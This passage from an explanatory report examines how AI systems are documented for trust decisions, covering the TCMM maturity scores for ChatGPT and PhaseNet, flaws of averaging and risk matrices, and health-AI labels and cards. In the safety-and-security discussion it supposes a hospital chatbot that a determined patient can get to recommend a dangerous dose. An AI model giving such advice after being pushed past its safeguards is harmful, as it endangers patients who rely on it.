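An expert familiar with the system then scores the five dimensions independently. There is no equivalent of the PCMM's cap, so a low score on one dimension does not limit the scores on the others.

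### The criteria for each level

The table summarises the criteria. The safety and security row and the usability row paraphrase the criteria in the 2025 paper. The other three rows combine the short labels on the 2024 poster with the reasons Steinmetz and colleagues give for the scores in their examples.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Performance is unknown | Tests cover only related tasks, or inspire little confidence | Tests cover the target task itself and include an estimate of uncertainty | Users can have high confidence in both the accuracy and the uncertainty figures |
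| Bias and robustness quantification | Nobody has considered bias, or nobody has measured robustness | Some study of both, but not for the target task | Biases are well defined, and robustness tests cover several kinds of change | The developer works to minimise bias and tests robustness continuously |
| Transparency | The system is a black box to its users | Expert users can form a rough idea of how it behaves | Users can form a useful idea | Users can form an accurate idea |
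| Safety and security | Nobody has considered either | Some safeguards against misuse and some security measures, perhaps undisclosed; user data may not be confidential | Strong safeguards; trusted parties handle security; inputs and outputs are confidential; the sources of training data are known | Safeguards withstand sophisticated misuse in tests; trusted parties manage all known threats and neutralise new ones; confidentiality is tight; training data are controlled |
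| Usability | No interface, or one for developers only | A basic interface that meets some needs, with training or documentation | An interface fully tested with users and refined; comprehensive training and documentation; attention to feedback | An interface tailored to the individual user; training aimed at the user's task; continuous improvement |

Performance characterization rates how much is known about the system's performance. A system that fails half the time can reach a high level if somebody has measured its failures carefully on the right task. The criteria changed a little between the two versions of the model. On the poster, knowledge of uncertainty appeared only at level 4, but in the 2025 examples an uncertainty estimate counts towards level 3.

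Bias here means a tendency to err in one direction or for one kind of case. Robustness is how well the system keeps performing when the input changes, for example when a recording is noisy. An expert scoring this dimension has to look for evidence of both.

Transparency depends on what users can work out about the system's behaviour. The poster describes the steps in terms of the user's mental model, which is their picture of what the system will do and why. The expert has a good deal of room for judgement in deciding whether that picture is useful or accurate.

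The task determines which parts of safety and security matter most. A system open to the public may need strong safeguards against misuse, while a national security organisation may be more concerned about outsiders tampering with the system. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that many AI models run on the vendor's computers, so whatever users type leaves their organisation. For an analyst working on confidential site reports, this could rule out a system however well it performs.

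Steinmetz and colleagues tie only one dimension, usability, directly to NASA's scale. They expect it to become important from about TRL 4, because it is hard to assess until an interface exists. A research prototype with a usability score of 1 may just be at an early stage.

### ChatGPT for nuclear science questions

Steinmetz and colleagues give ChatGPT a score of 2 for performance characterization. Their evidence is its rankings on two public benchmarks: 32nd on ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, and 50th on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Neither benchmark tests nuclear science specifically. ChatGPT also provides no measure of uncertainty with its answers.

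Better rankings would not have raised this score, because the tests were on the wrong subject. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute the low score to a lack of suitable benchmarks, but they also recommend testing the model on NuclearQA, a set of 100 questions directly relevant to the task. This suggests that at least one suitable benchmark was available and only needed to be run.

Bias and robustness also receive a 2, for a similar reason. Researchers had studied both, but not on questions close to the analyst's. ChatGPT does warn users about some of its biases and about the date its training data end.

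ChatGPT scores only 1 for transparency. It will explain an answer when asked, which counts towards level 2. But users cannot access the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, so they cannot use techniques that examine the model from the inside. Steinmetz and colleagues worry about this score most, because the analyst must be able to explain any conclusion and attribute it to a source. Judging by this example, any model whose developer keeps the weights private would be limited to level 1, even if it cited a source for every sentence.

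ChatGPT scores 2 for safety and security. Its maker, OpenAI, had built advanced safeguards and done red teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Steinmetz and colleagues place both the safeguards and the red teaming at level 3. But the training data are private, and the analyst's questions go to OpenAI, which in this example is an outside party that the analyst's organisation does not trust.

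Usability receives a 3, the highest of the five scores, because the interface is intuitive and customisable, the documentation is useful and users can give feedback. The reasons given don't include usability testing, which level 3 requires. A stricter expert might have asked for evidence of testing before awarding more than a 2.

These scores illustrate the method and do not describe current models. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and anyone considering a newer model would have to do the scoring again, using that model's test results and its developer's terms.

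### PhaseNet for seismic recordings from Italy

The second example is a more specialised system that analyses seismic recordings. A seismic station records an event's fast primary waves, then its slower secondary waves. Marking when each arrives is called phase picking, and analysts need these times to work out where the event happened and whether it was an earthquake or a mining explosion. PhaseNet is a neural network that picks phases. Steinmetz and colleagues score an ensemble, a group of PhaseNet models whose combined results also provide an estimate of uncertainty. The models learned from INSTANCE, a public collection of Italian recordings, and the target task is picking phases in recordings of Italian events.

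Performance characterization receives a 3 because there are results for this specific task, and they include an estimate of uncertainty. The score does not depend on how good those results are. An ensemble that found 95% of real arrivals and one that found only 60% would both receive a 3 if researchers had tested them the same way.

The target task is restricted to Italy, so a monitoring agency that wanted to use the ensemble on recordings from another region would have a different target task, and the Italian results would be only related evidence. By the reasoning applied to ChatGPT, the performance score would then probably fall to 2 until somebody tested the ensemble on local recordings, even though the software had not changed.

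The ensemble receives only a 1 for bias and robustness. Researchers had identified some sources of bias and measured bias in the data, which is level 2 work, but nobody had calculated how robust the system was. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of noise or altered data as a first step. The seven-dimension version scores bias and robustness separately, so the ensemble would probably have received a 2 for bias and a 1 for robustness, and a reader could have seen from the scores that robustness needed work.

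Transparency receives a 2, one level higher than ChatGPT's score. Users can access the model weights and the training process, and can see performance broken down by region. Expert users can therefore get a rough idea of how the system behaves by experimenting with it, although this takes effort.

Safety and security receive a 1 because there are no safeguards and nobody had considered security. The public training data meet part of level 3 but do not raise the score. Usability also receives a 1 because users of the ensemble must write Python code. Steinmetz and colleagues note that SeisBench, an existing interface, could raise this to a 2 with little technical work.

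Both sets of scores range from 1 to 3, averaging 2.0 for ChatGPT and 1.6 for PhaseNet. The averages alone could mislead a reader into trusting ChatGPT more, because they don't show that the seismic analyst has performance figures for the target task while the nonproliferation analyst has none for nuclear questions. PhaseNet's average is lower because it is a research tool without safeguards or a convenient interface, which may not matter much to a specialist working offline. Oberkampf and colleagues' objection to averaging also applies here.

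### The scoring rule

A system has to meet every criterion of a level to reach it. Steinmetz and colleagues also say the expert should assign "only the lowest level entirely satisfied", which is confusing. Read literally, this would give a 1 to a system that satisfied levels 1, 2 and 3, and no system could score higher. They cannot have meant this, since they give ChatGPT a 3 for usability and PhaseNet a 3 for performance.

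The examples fit a simpler rule, in which the score is the highest level for which the system meets all the criteria, including those of the levels below. Level 1 has no requirements, so every system scores at least a 1.

If each dimension is divided into strands, its score is the lowest level that any strand has reached. Safety and security, for example, covers safeguards, security measures, confidentiality and training data. ChatGPT is at level 3 for safeguards but at level 2 for confidentiality and training data, so it scores 2 on this dimension. PhaseNet is at level 3 for training data but at level 1 for safeguards and security measures, so it scores 1.

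Improving any other strand leaves the score unchanged. If OpenAI had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards, the analyst would still have given it a 2 for safety and security, because the analyst's questions would still have gone to an outside company. This is reasonable in a high-consequence setting, where one serious weakness can cause harm, but the scores may not reflect a developer's real progress.

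Steinmetz and colleagues partly compensate for this by letting the expert note any criteria that the system meets at higher levels. In their table, PhaseNet is at level 1 for usability, with a note at level 2 that SeisBench is available. The PCMM would instead award a fraction such as 1.5. The note is more informative because a reader can see what the system already has and what it lacks, but this information is lost if someone copies only the five numbers into a briefing.

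Applying the rule still requires judgement, and Steinmetz and colleagues admit that the criteria are somewhat subjective because they have to fit many kinds of AI system. For example, the written criteria mention red teaming at level 4, as a test of whether safeguards withstand sophisticated misuse, but the ChatGPT table lists it at level 3. This does not affect ChatGPT's score, because its other strands keep it at level 2. But two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a system without such weaknesses had reached level 4.

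### Three uses for the scores

Steinmetz and colleagues propose using the TCMM to help users calibrate their trust, to compare a system with a task's requirements, and to identify where more research is needed.

The scores put the performance figures in context for readers deciding how much to trust a system. The level 2 beside ChatGPT's ranking of 32nd on ScienceQA shows that the ranking comes from a different task, so it may not reflect what ChatGPT knows about reactors. The level 3 for the seismic ensemble shows that its performance figures apply to the analyst's task. Steinmetz and colleagues report that the maturity model has been very useful in their own conversations about trust, but they did not test whether it changes how much users trust a system.

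The second use closely resembles the PCMM's comparison of actual and required levels. Suppose the nonproliferation analyst's office required level 3 for performance, for bias and robustness, and for safety and security, and level 2 for the rest. These requirements are invented, and the last column follows from the criteria and the reasons given for ChatGPT's scores.

| Dimension | ChatGPT's score | Required | Shortfall | What would be needed |
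|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 | 1 | Tests on nuclear questions, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 3 | 1 | Studies of both on nuclear questions |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | 1 | Access to the model's weights |
| Safety and security | 2 | 3 | 1 | Confidential handling by a trusted party, and known sources of training data |
| Usability | 3 | 2 | none | Nothing |

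The four shortfalls are the same size but require different responses. The office could commission tests on nuclear questions itself, for both performance and robustness. It would need the developer's agreement to obtain the weights or change where the data go, so it would have to negotiate or choose another system. Steinmetz and colleagues want the scores to start this kind of conversation between users and developers, including about the cost of meeting each need.

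An office that set required levels would also have to decide whether they were sensible. The TCMM has no fixed pass mark for high-consequence work, so whether level 3 is a good requirement depends on the reasoning of whoever chose it. The PCMM gives slightly more guidance, since each level comes with a description of the kind of decision it commonly suits. Level 0, for instance, suits early studies with little at stake, and level 3 suits decisions that depend mainly on the simulation.

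The third use is to direct research. If a system falls short because nobody has a good method for testing a property, the gap is a problem for researchers as well as the developer. In the two examples, most of the gaps have known remedies, such as running an existing set of questions, testing with noisy recordings or adding an available interface. Transparency is harder to improve, because even with access to the weights, expert users of PhaseNet could form only a rough picture of its behaviour.

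Steinmetz and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2025 and have since revised it, keeping the same five dimensions. Neither Sandia nor Los Alamos appears to have published scores for any other AI system. The PCMM, by comparison, is in its fourth generation, after years of use on simulations whose results Sandia needed.

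## What maturity levels leave out

Someone deciding whether to adopt an AI system needs to know how often it is wrong, in what way and under what conditions. The TCMM's five levels measure only how thoroughly people have studied and built the system. Users of the PCMM, the older scale for simulations, often confused these two kinds of information, and readers of the TCMM could easily do the same.

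### Maturity and performance

In a hypothetical case, a nonproliferation office is choosing between two tools that search satellite images for undeclared construction at nuclear sites. Researchers have tested the first tool thoroughly on this job, including how well analysts do when they use it, and found that it misses 40% of the construction. Nobody has tested the second tool on nuclear sites, but it misses only 3% of construction at ordinary factories. For performance characterization, the first tool is at level 4 and the second is at level 2. An office that saw only the levels would probably choose the first.

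That could well be a mistake. The office's experts might think there is a three in four chance that the second tool's skill carries over to nuclear sites. They might expect it to miss 5% of the building work if the skill carries over and 80% if it doesn't. On average it would then miss 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 80%, or about 24%, far less than the first tool. But an office that could not risk missing more than half of the building work should still choose the first tool, because the second has a one in four chance of missing 80%. To decide, the office needs both the miss rates and the levels, which indicate how far it can rely on those rates.

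Steinmetz and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the two together, but their own paper partly separates them. The text gives the seismic ensemble's recall as 0.80 ± 0.05, meaning that it finds about four in five of the real wave arrivals. The scoring table mentions only the test data and the method of estimating uncertainty, so anyone who copied it into a briefing would omit the recall, which is the number a seismic analyst most needs.

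The word "maturity" probably adds to the confusion. Hills and colleagues changed "Maturity Level" to "Level" in the column headings of their 2013 revision of the PCMM because the longer phrase implied a grading system. The TCMM still uses the word. Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 aspirational for most AI systems and say that a lower level is often the right target, but a reader used to school marks would be unlikely to guess this.

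### Different systems at the same level

Since one weakness can hold down the score for a whole dimension, very different systems can share a level. If each of the four strands of safety and security could be at any of the four levels, there would be 256 combinations, of which 175 would score 1, 65 would score 2, 15 would score 3 and one would score 4. A system that scores 1 could therefore have no protection at all, or be excellent apart from a single gap.

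Engineers face a similar problem when they give a whole machine the TRL of its least ready part. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) draws on interviews with staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google. A director at Raytheon, a defence company, said this method quickly shows managers which parts need more resources. An engineering manager at BP said it can also alarm senior management, and gave the example of a blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency. If its new valves are at level 3 because nobody has tested them under the sea, the entire device is also at level 3, even though engineers could raise the valves to level 5 with little effort by testing them in a pressure chamber.

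The TCMM handles this somewhat better, because the expert can add notes on any higher-level criteria the system already meets. But the notes don't include the time or money needed to meet the rest. A product designer at Google also wanted this information about technologies on the TRL scale.

Another difficulty is that the TCMM gives safety and security a single score. Safety means preventing harm from the system, and security means preventing harm to it, such as tampering. A hospital might be considering two chatbots. One keeps every conversation confidential but has only basic safeguards, so a determined patient can get it to recommend a dangerous dose. The other reliably refuses such requests but sends every conversation to an outside company. Both could score 2 for safety and security, but the hospital should prefer the second for general advice on a public website and the first for helping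 doctors with patient records.

Steinmetz and colleagues let users treat some criteria as vital and others as irrelevant. This works well for one organisation with one task. But if one hospital treats confidentiality as irrelevant and another treats it as vital, a score of 3 means different things at the two hospitals, and neither can safely reuse the other's scores.

### Errors, conditions and testers

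Two systems can make the same number of errors in equally thorough tests and still differ greatly in value. Consider two scanners that check 10,000 shipping containers, 100 of which hold smuggled nuclear material. The first misses 40 of these and raises 10 false alarms. The second misses 2 and raises 48 false alarms. Both make 50 errors and could have the same performance level, but a border agency would much prefer the second. Steinmetz and colleagues note that users in high-consequence settings may tolerate extra false alarms to avoid missing one real case. Users need to see the two error rates separately to apply this preference.

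The American Patriot missile defence system has made both kinds of error. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test military systems, describes how during the 1991 Gulf War it failed to engage a missile that went on to kill 28 US soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. In Iraq in 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

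The tests before the 2003 war included a few attempts to intercept aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests. The operators had time to work out that the two aircraft were not missiles, but they had been trained to trust the system. Knowing which kinds of flight the tests had omitted would have been more useful to them than knowing how extensive the testing had been.

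The TCMM partly addresses this. To reach level 3 for bias and robustness, a developer must tell users the conditions in which they should and should not use the system. A reader who sees a 3 therefore knows that this guidance exists, but still has to find and read it.

A system can also fail because it fits poorly with what surrounds it. For *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016), Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues asked 113 users to choose the most and least critical problems from a list of 15, shown five at a time. The four ranked most critical were all things that TRLs do not cover: how components work together, the interfaces between them, the effect of changing a component or its environment, and the readiness of the whole system. An AI tool that reads medical records could have similar trouble if a hospital's old software supplied the records in an unexpected format.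 The TCMM does not require measuring how well people do their whole job with the system until level 4 for performance.

A reader also cannot tell from a level who did the testing. This matters because, as Razin and Alexander point out, vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whether or not the system deserves it. The TCMM requires trusted parties to handle some security measures, but its performance criteria don't require independent tests, so a system could reach level 3 on its developer's own test results. The PCMM, by contrast, requires independent review for its top level.

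The date of the tests matters too. Razin and Alexander argue that one assessment is not enough, because a system's trustworthiness depends on its users' goals, the environment and the level of risk. NASA has a rule for hardware that covers some of these changes. Olechowski and colleagues explain that a component keeps TRL 9 only in an identical configuration and environment, and drops to level 5 in a different configuration. Steinmetz and colleagues have no equivalent rule for software updates. A careful user would score the system again after an update, but may not realise there has been one if the scores come without a version number or date.

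### Averaging the levels

Maturity levels form an ordinal scale, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them are not. Averaging the levels treats each step as equal, even though moving from level 1 to level 2 might take a week and moving from 3 to 4 might take years.

The numbers assigned to the levels can determine which system has the higher average. If system A scores 2 on all five dimensions, its average is 2.0. If system B scores 3 on two dimensions and 1 on the other three, its average is 1.8. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would keep them in the same order, but B's average would rise to 2.6 while A's stayed at 2.0.

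Engineers have nevertheless done arithmetic with readiness levels. The system readiness level combines the TRLs of a system's components with ratings of the connections between them to produce a number between 0 and 1. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objected that several major defence programmes had adopted it without enough scrutiny of its realism or mathematical validity. Fahimian and Behdinan, in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, warn that calculations with TRLs give incorrect results because the scale is ordinal. A team at the farm machinery maker John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that they had tried the system readiness level and given up on it because the mathematics didn't work.

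Some AI maturity models also encourage averaging. *AI Trust Framework and Maturity Model* (Mylrea and Robinson, 2023) uses levels from 0 to 3 that double as weights. In its example, an invented company's chatbot scores 3 for transparency and accountability, 2 for manual reviews, 2 for protection against tampering with training data, and 1 for control over where its data come from and how the company keeps them. The paper lists these scores separately and suggests remedies for each. But a reader who averaged them would get 2, which would hide the fact that the company doesn't actively manage its data records.

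Hills and colleagues also oppose summary indexes, because such indexes lose too much information and can seem more precise than they are. Sandia's assessors have typically presented PCMM results in a radar plot, a chart with one spoke for each item, where a low score remains visible.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that converts ratings of how often something might happen and how bad it would be into a priority, such as low, medium or high. Organisations use risk matrices in areas as varied as terrorism and road building. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can receive the same rating, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger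 one.

Even the simplest matrix shows how this happens. It has two categories for frequency, divided at a 50% chance per year, and two for severity, divided at a loss of £50 million. A hazard above both thresholds is high priority, a hazard above only one is medium, and a hazard above neither is low.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
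| A | 65% | £10 million | £6.5 million | medium |
| B | 40% | £35 million | £14 million | low |
| C | 10% | £65 million | £6.5 million | medium |

Hazard B has the lowest rating but more than twice the expected loss of either A or C. It falls just short of both thresholds, while A and C are each well above one and far below the other.

In this example, each hazard's probability in percent and its loss in millions add up to 75, so the likelier hazards are less severe. Among hazards that fit this pattern, every medium-rated one has a smaller expected loss than every low-rated one. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low hazard would always pick the smaller risk, whereas a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated in this way. Such cases are quite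 common, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), because many organisations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones.

The TCMM keeps its five scores separate, so it is not a risk matrix. Cox's results would become directly relevant if an organisation combined the levels with another factor, such as the importance of the task, to decide which systems to approve. Even without a matrix, a reader who treats maturity as a measure of quality could make a similar mistake. If an office spends most of its testing budget on the systems it doubts, those systems will have the highest performance levels but may also be the worst, in which case choosing by level would be worse than choosing at random.

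### Disagreement between raters

Cox also found that different users of a matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to interpret the categories for themselves. Readiness levels have this problem too. An engineering manager at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that the person who favours a technology inevitably rates it higher than everyone else. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, reviewers read the same definition and disagreed about whether it required a physical test or only a simulation. Sometimes the only person who knows a technology well enough to rate it is the one leading its development, who may be optimistic or competing for funds.

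TRL users disagree about how much subjectivity matters. In the survey by Tomaschek and colleagues, respondents chose it as the most critical problem in a set 123 times and as the least critical 106 times.

Steinmetz and colleagues give only one set of TCMM scores for each example, so nobody can tell from the paper how closely two experts would agree. To find out, researchers would need several experts to score the same systems separately. The percentage of matching scores would not be enough, because experts who mostly give 2s and 3s will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

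κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two experts might score 20 systems on one dimension, each giving twelve 2s and eight 3s, and agree on 14, for an observed agreement of 0.70. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so kappa is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

Disagreements also accumulate across dimensions. If two experts had an 85% chance of agreeing on each dimension, independently of the others, they would give a system the same level on all five dimensions only 44% of the time. A difference of one level may decide whether a system meets an office's requirements.

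Sandia tried to make PCMM scores more consistent through several revisions. After three generations, Hills and colleagues found that teams still varied significantly in how they carried out an assessment, what they thought it was for and how they interpreted the descriptions. For the fourth generation, they clarified the descriptions and trained a pool of experts. They also recommended that customers, analysts, developers and experimentalists score a simulation together, with a PCMM expert on the team. They tried this on four projects, but only one team scored each project, so the trial could not show whether separate teams would give the same scores.

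Even inconsistent ratings can be informative. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes, in which those whose technologies had reached at least TRL 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. Programmes with less mature technologies ran 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%. This doesn't prove that waiting for level 7 prevents delays, because easier programmes may both reach it sooner and have fewer problems afterwards. Another study they cite found no significant correlation between doing a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance. The TCMM does not yet have a track record of this kind.

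Steinmetz and colleagues hope to prompt conversations between developers and users. In these conversations, a disagreement between two experts can be useful because each has to explain the evidence for their score. A hospital committee that asks why a system received a 2 for performance can find out what the developer tested and how often the system failed. If the developer is absent, the committee needs the error rates, test conditions, date and testers' names in writing alongside the levels.

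## Labels and layered cards

Another way to shorten a technical record is to print its main facts under fixed headings and let the reader judge them, as food and medicine labels do. Researchers have tested one such label, the drug facts box, in several randomised trials. Labels for AI systems copy the layout, but most of their designers have not run comparable tests. However, researchers have tried out the Impact Assessment Card on readers. This card summarises the risks and benefits of one use of AI.

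The designs differ mainly in their intended reader. A clinician, a hospital committee and a patient make different decisions, and each label omits what its designers thought that reader did not need.

### Labels for clinicians

The Model Facts label began with a question about misuse. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimated patients' risk of dying in hospital when they were admitted. It did well in tests, including on data from other hospitals. Its developers wanted doctors to use it to start early conversations about goals of care and palliative treatment, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should get a bed in intensive care.

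The mortality model had learned from patients who had already received treatment, so its scores reflected the effects of that treatment. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research described a similar model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The asthma patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such scores to allocate beds would deny these patients the care that had kept them alive. An early one-page fact sheet for the mortality model, described in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, therefore carried a warning to doctors not to use it to prioritise admission to intensive care or to limit treatment.

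Model Facts turns that fact sheet into a standard page. Its sections cover the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model calculates the score, validation and performance, uses and directions, warnings, and other information. The example page, for a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in an intensive care unit without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically. Performance figures cannot replace such warnings, but Sendak and colleagues say that publications about machine-learning models seldom include them.

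The label also gives results for the hospital where the clinician works. Sendak and colleagues compare this with choosing antibiotics, which doctors do partly by how well each drug works against local bacteria. A hospital that adopts the model from elsewhere needs a new label, and somebody has to revise the label whenever the model changes. Duke University's health innovation institute, where the label originated, makes labels for its machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. A hospital that buys dozens of tools from outside vendors would find this harder because it would have to produce the local results itself.

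Sendak and colleagues wrote the label for clinicians who already have the system, and expected the people approving it to use other documents, such as the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises a device. The label therefore has no sections on price, funding or data security. Mingels and colleagues found in the Netherlands that it also omits some details clinicians want. Sendak and colleagues did not consider the label ready for adoption and asked others to test and criticise it.

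### Cards for hospital committees

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US association of health systems and technology companies, designed a longer document, the *Applied Model Card Template*. The early draft from 2024 covers uses and warnings, as Model Facts does, and adds much that a purchasing committee would ask about, including regulatory approval, security accreditations, maintenance, reimbursement, any third-party foundation model in the product, and who funded the work.

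Funding can matter more than it seems. In a Medicare pilot in six US states, AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. A committee that knew about the payment terms would have good reason to check the refusals first, although the terms do not prove that the vendors tuned their systems to refuse.

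CHAI's card reports performance under three headings: usefulness and efficacy, fairness, and safety. Under each, the developer states the goal of the metric, the result, an interpretation, the type of test and the data behind it. The interpretation partly addresses the complaint of the clinician who understood every metric but could not tell whether the value was good. But the developer both writes the interpretation and chooses the metric. If one vendor of sepsis alerts reported the share of cases caught and another reported the share of alerts that were correct, the committee would be unable to compare them, even if both vendors had filled in every field.

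A committee also needs to know which figures have been independently checked. *SMART* (Lohachab, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a sepsis model from the health records company Epic. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent validation found 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper's own design, the SMART card, has separate fields for the developer's claimed results and the validated results.

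They illustrate this with an invented card for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, over the next 12 months. The card lists an AUC of 0.78 among the claimed results and marks the validated results "pending". A card with a single performance field would have shown only the 0.78, and a committee could easily have taken it for an established result.

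SMART's seven sections cover the model's details, intended use, data, inputs and outputs, performance, methods, and risks and monitoring. It defines patient groups with standard medical codes, so a hospital can use software to search its records for matching patients. The patients in the example are adults aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis and at least a year of records. Such a search could help clinicians check whether the patients in the training data resemble their own.

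SMART also records who reviewed, published or withdrew each version of a card, and stores a digital fingerprint of the file on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. If Anthropic had published its system cards this way, anyone who had summarised one could have checked whether their copy was still current. The fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the file since publication, not whether its claims are true. Lohachab and colleagues tested the software and the ledger with example cards, but did not test whether committees make better decisions with SMART.

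### Labels for patients

Patients rarely choose the AI systems that hospitals use on them, but they may have to wear a device, agree to a procedure or decide whether to worry about an alert. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (Yoo, Stroud and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 American patients who had experience of primary or heart care. One had worn a heart monitor for ten days and pressed a button whenever he felt an irregular beat. Nobody had told him that the device analysed every beat, so he spent the ten days afraid of missing an important one. One line of directions would have spared him this fear, without any accuracy figure.

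Yoo and colleagues showed the participants draft labels for two products: a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and a system that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Each label had eight screens, which covered a summary, how the product works, directions, warnings, accuracy, limitations, whether the patient's own clinician recommends it, and its regulatory status. The last two are outside cues of trust, since they tell the patient what others have concluded about the product rather than how it works.

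Half the participants said that regulatory status raised or lowered their trust. The watch app's label showed FDA clearance. The surgical system's label showed none, and one participant said of it, "you've taken a lot of the wind out of my sails". Some seemed to stop considering the technology once they had read its regulatory status. Yoo and colleagues worry that patients may take approval to mean that a product carries no risk or that its training data were representative. The study did not measure trust with a questionnaire, and with 18 volunteers it cannot show how common these reactions are.

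Readers who cannot assess the evidence can sensibly rely on a regulator or a doctor, but that outside judgement is also the most compressed summary on the label. A patient who sees only "cleared by the FDA" cannot tell whether the device barely met the standard or far exceeded it, or what the regulator examined.

The summary screen also shows how easily a short label can mislead. It lists the watch app's accuracy as 84%, which is described on the accuracy screen as 84 correct predictions out of 100. But the figure is a positive predictive value, so it covers only the occasions when the app reported a problem and leaves out the people with atrial fibrillation it missed. The sensitivity, which accounts for those people, was behind a "read more" button. One participant said she would probably not trust anything below 75%, and on this label she would have applied that threshold to a number that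 excluded missed cases.

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, wanted one label to serve both patients and clinicians. They consider the Duke and CHAI labels too full of metrics and jargon for both patients and typical clinicians. The first level of their own label is written for the reading age of an American sixth-grader, about 11 or 12, and is followed by more detail for clinicians. The warnings cover whether the product is suitable in a crisis and where to turn if it isn't, because a chatbot's user may be in danger when nobody else is present.

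Moon and colleagues' label has 40 fields, by a count of its table of contents, and only seven of them are in the clinicians' layer. A patient choosing an app would still face 33, however simple the wording. Two of Yoo and colleagues' participants, who saw a shorter label, said they would rather have a doctor explain it. Moon and colleagues have not yet tested their label. Its use would be voluntary, so developers with unflattering answers could decline to fill it in.

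### Nutrition labels and ratings

People often call these documents nutrition labels. The Dataset Nutrition Label, an early example, standardised what developers disclose about training data. Moon and colleagues use the same term for CHAI's card, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) made the comparison in a letter about US rules on AI in health records.

Comparing AI labels to nutrition labels overstates what the AI labels do. Food manufacturers have to report the same nutrients in the same units, so a shopper can compare two cereals in seconds. CHAI's card and the patient labels standardise the headings but mostly let the developer choose what to measure and on whom. They help readers notice omissions, but they don't make products comparable.

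A rating converts the facts into a grade, a colour or a number of stars. It is quicker to read than any label, but has the same weakness as the grade in the earlier example of two systems. Some labels include a rating, such as CHAI's field for clinical risk level, and readers may well look at it first.

The formats compare as follows, with the last column showing some of what a hospital committee would still have to ask for.

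| Format | Intended reader | Distinctive fields | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Facts | Clinician using the system | Local results; warnings against specific misuses | Funding, security, price |
| Applied Model Card | Not named; its fields suit buyers | Funding; outside components; interpretation of each result | Fixed metrics; results at the buyer's own site |
| SMART card | Institution assessing a model | Claimed and validated results side by side; coded patient groups; version history | A short version for clinicians or patients |
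| Yoo and colleagues' label | Patient | Clinician's recommendation; regulatory status | Privacy, funding, version history |
| Moon and colleagues' label | Patient, with a layer for clinicians | Suitability in a crisis; cost to the user; data sharing | Results at a particular hospital |

### One record in two wordings

A more ambitious kind of layered card draws its layers from a database instead of a form. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects published test results for AI models and attaches four signals to them. Reproducibility covers whether the report contains the settings needed to rerun the test. Completeness is the share of a benchmark's documentation fields that are filled in. Provenance identifies whether the developer or an outside party reported the result. Comparability flags scores that differ between reporters or test set-ups.

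Each score also has an address that shows exactly what it measures. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" comes from one group of advanced problems within a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only "99.4% on MATH" might assume that the score covered the whole benchmark.

The cards have two modes, which draw on the same records. Research mode is for people who run or study tests. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators, policymakers and other non-technical readers, and reduces each benchmark to what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said such readers need clear takeaways because they have little time.

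Suppose a report omits the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens, which caps their length. In research mode, the reader sees a reproducibility flag and a list of the missing fields, *temperature* and *max_tokens*. In summary mode, the same flag becomes "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

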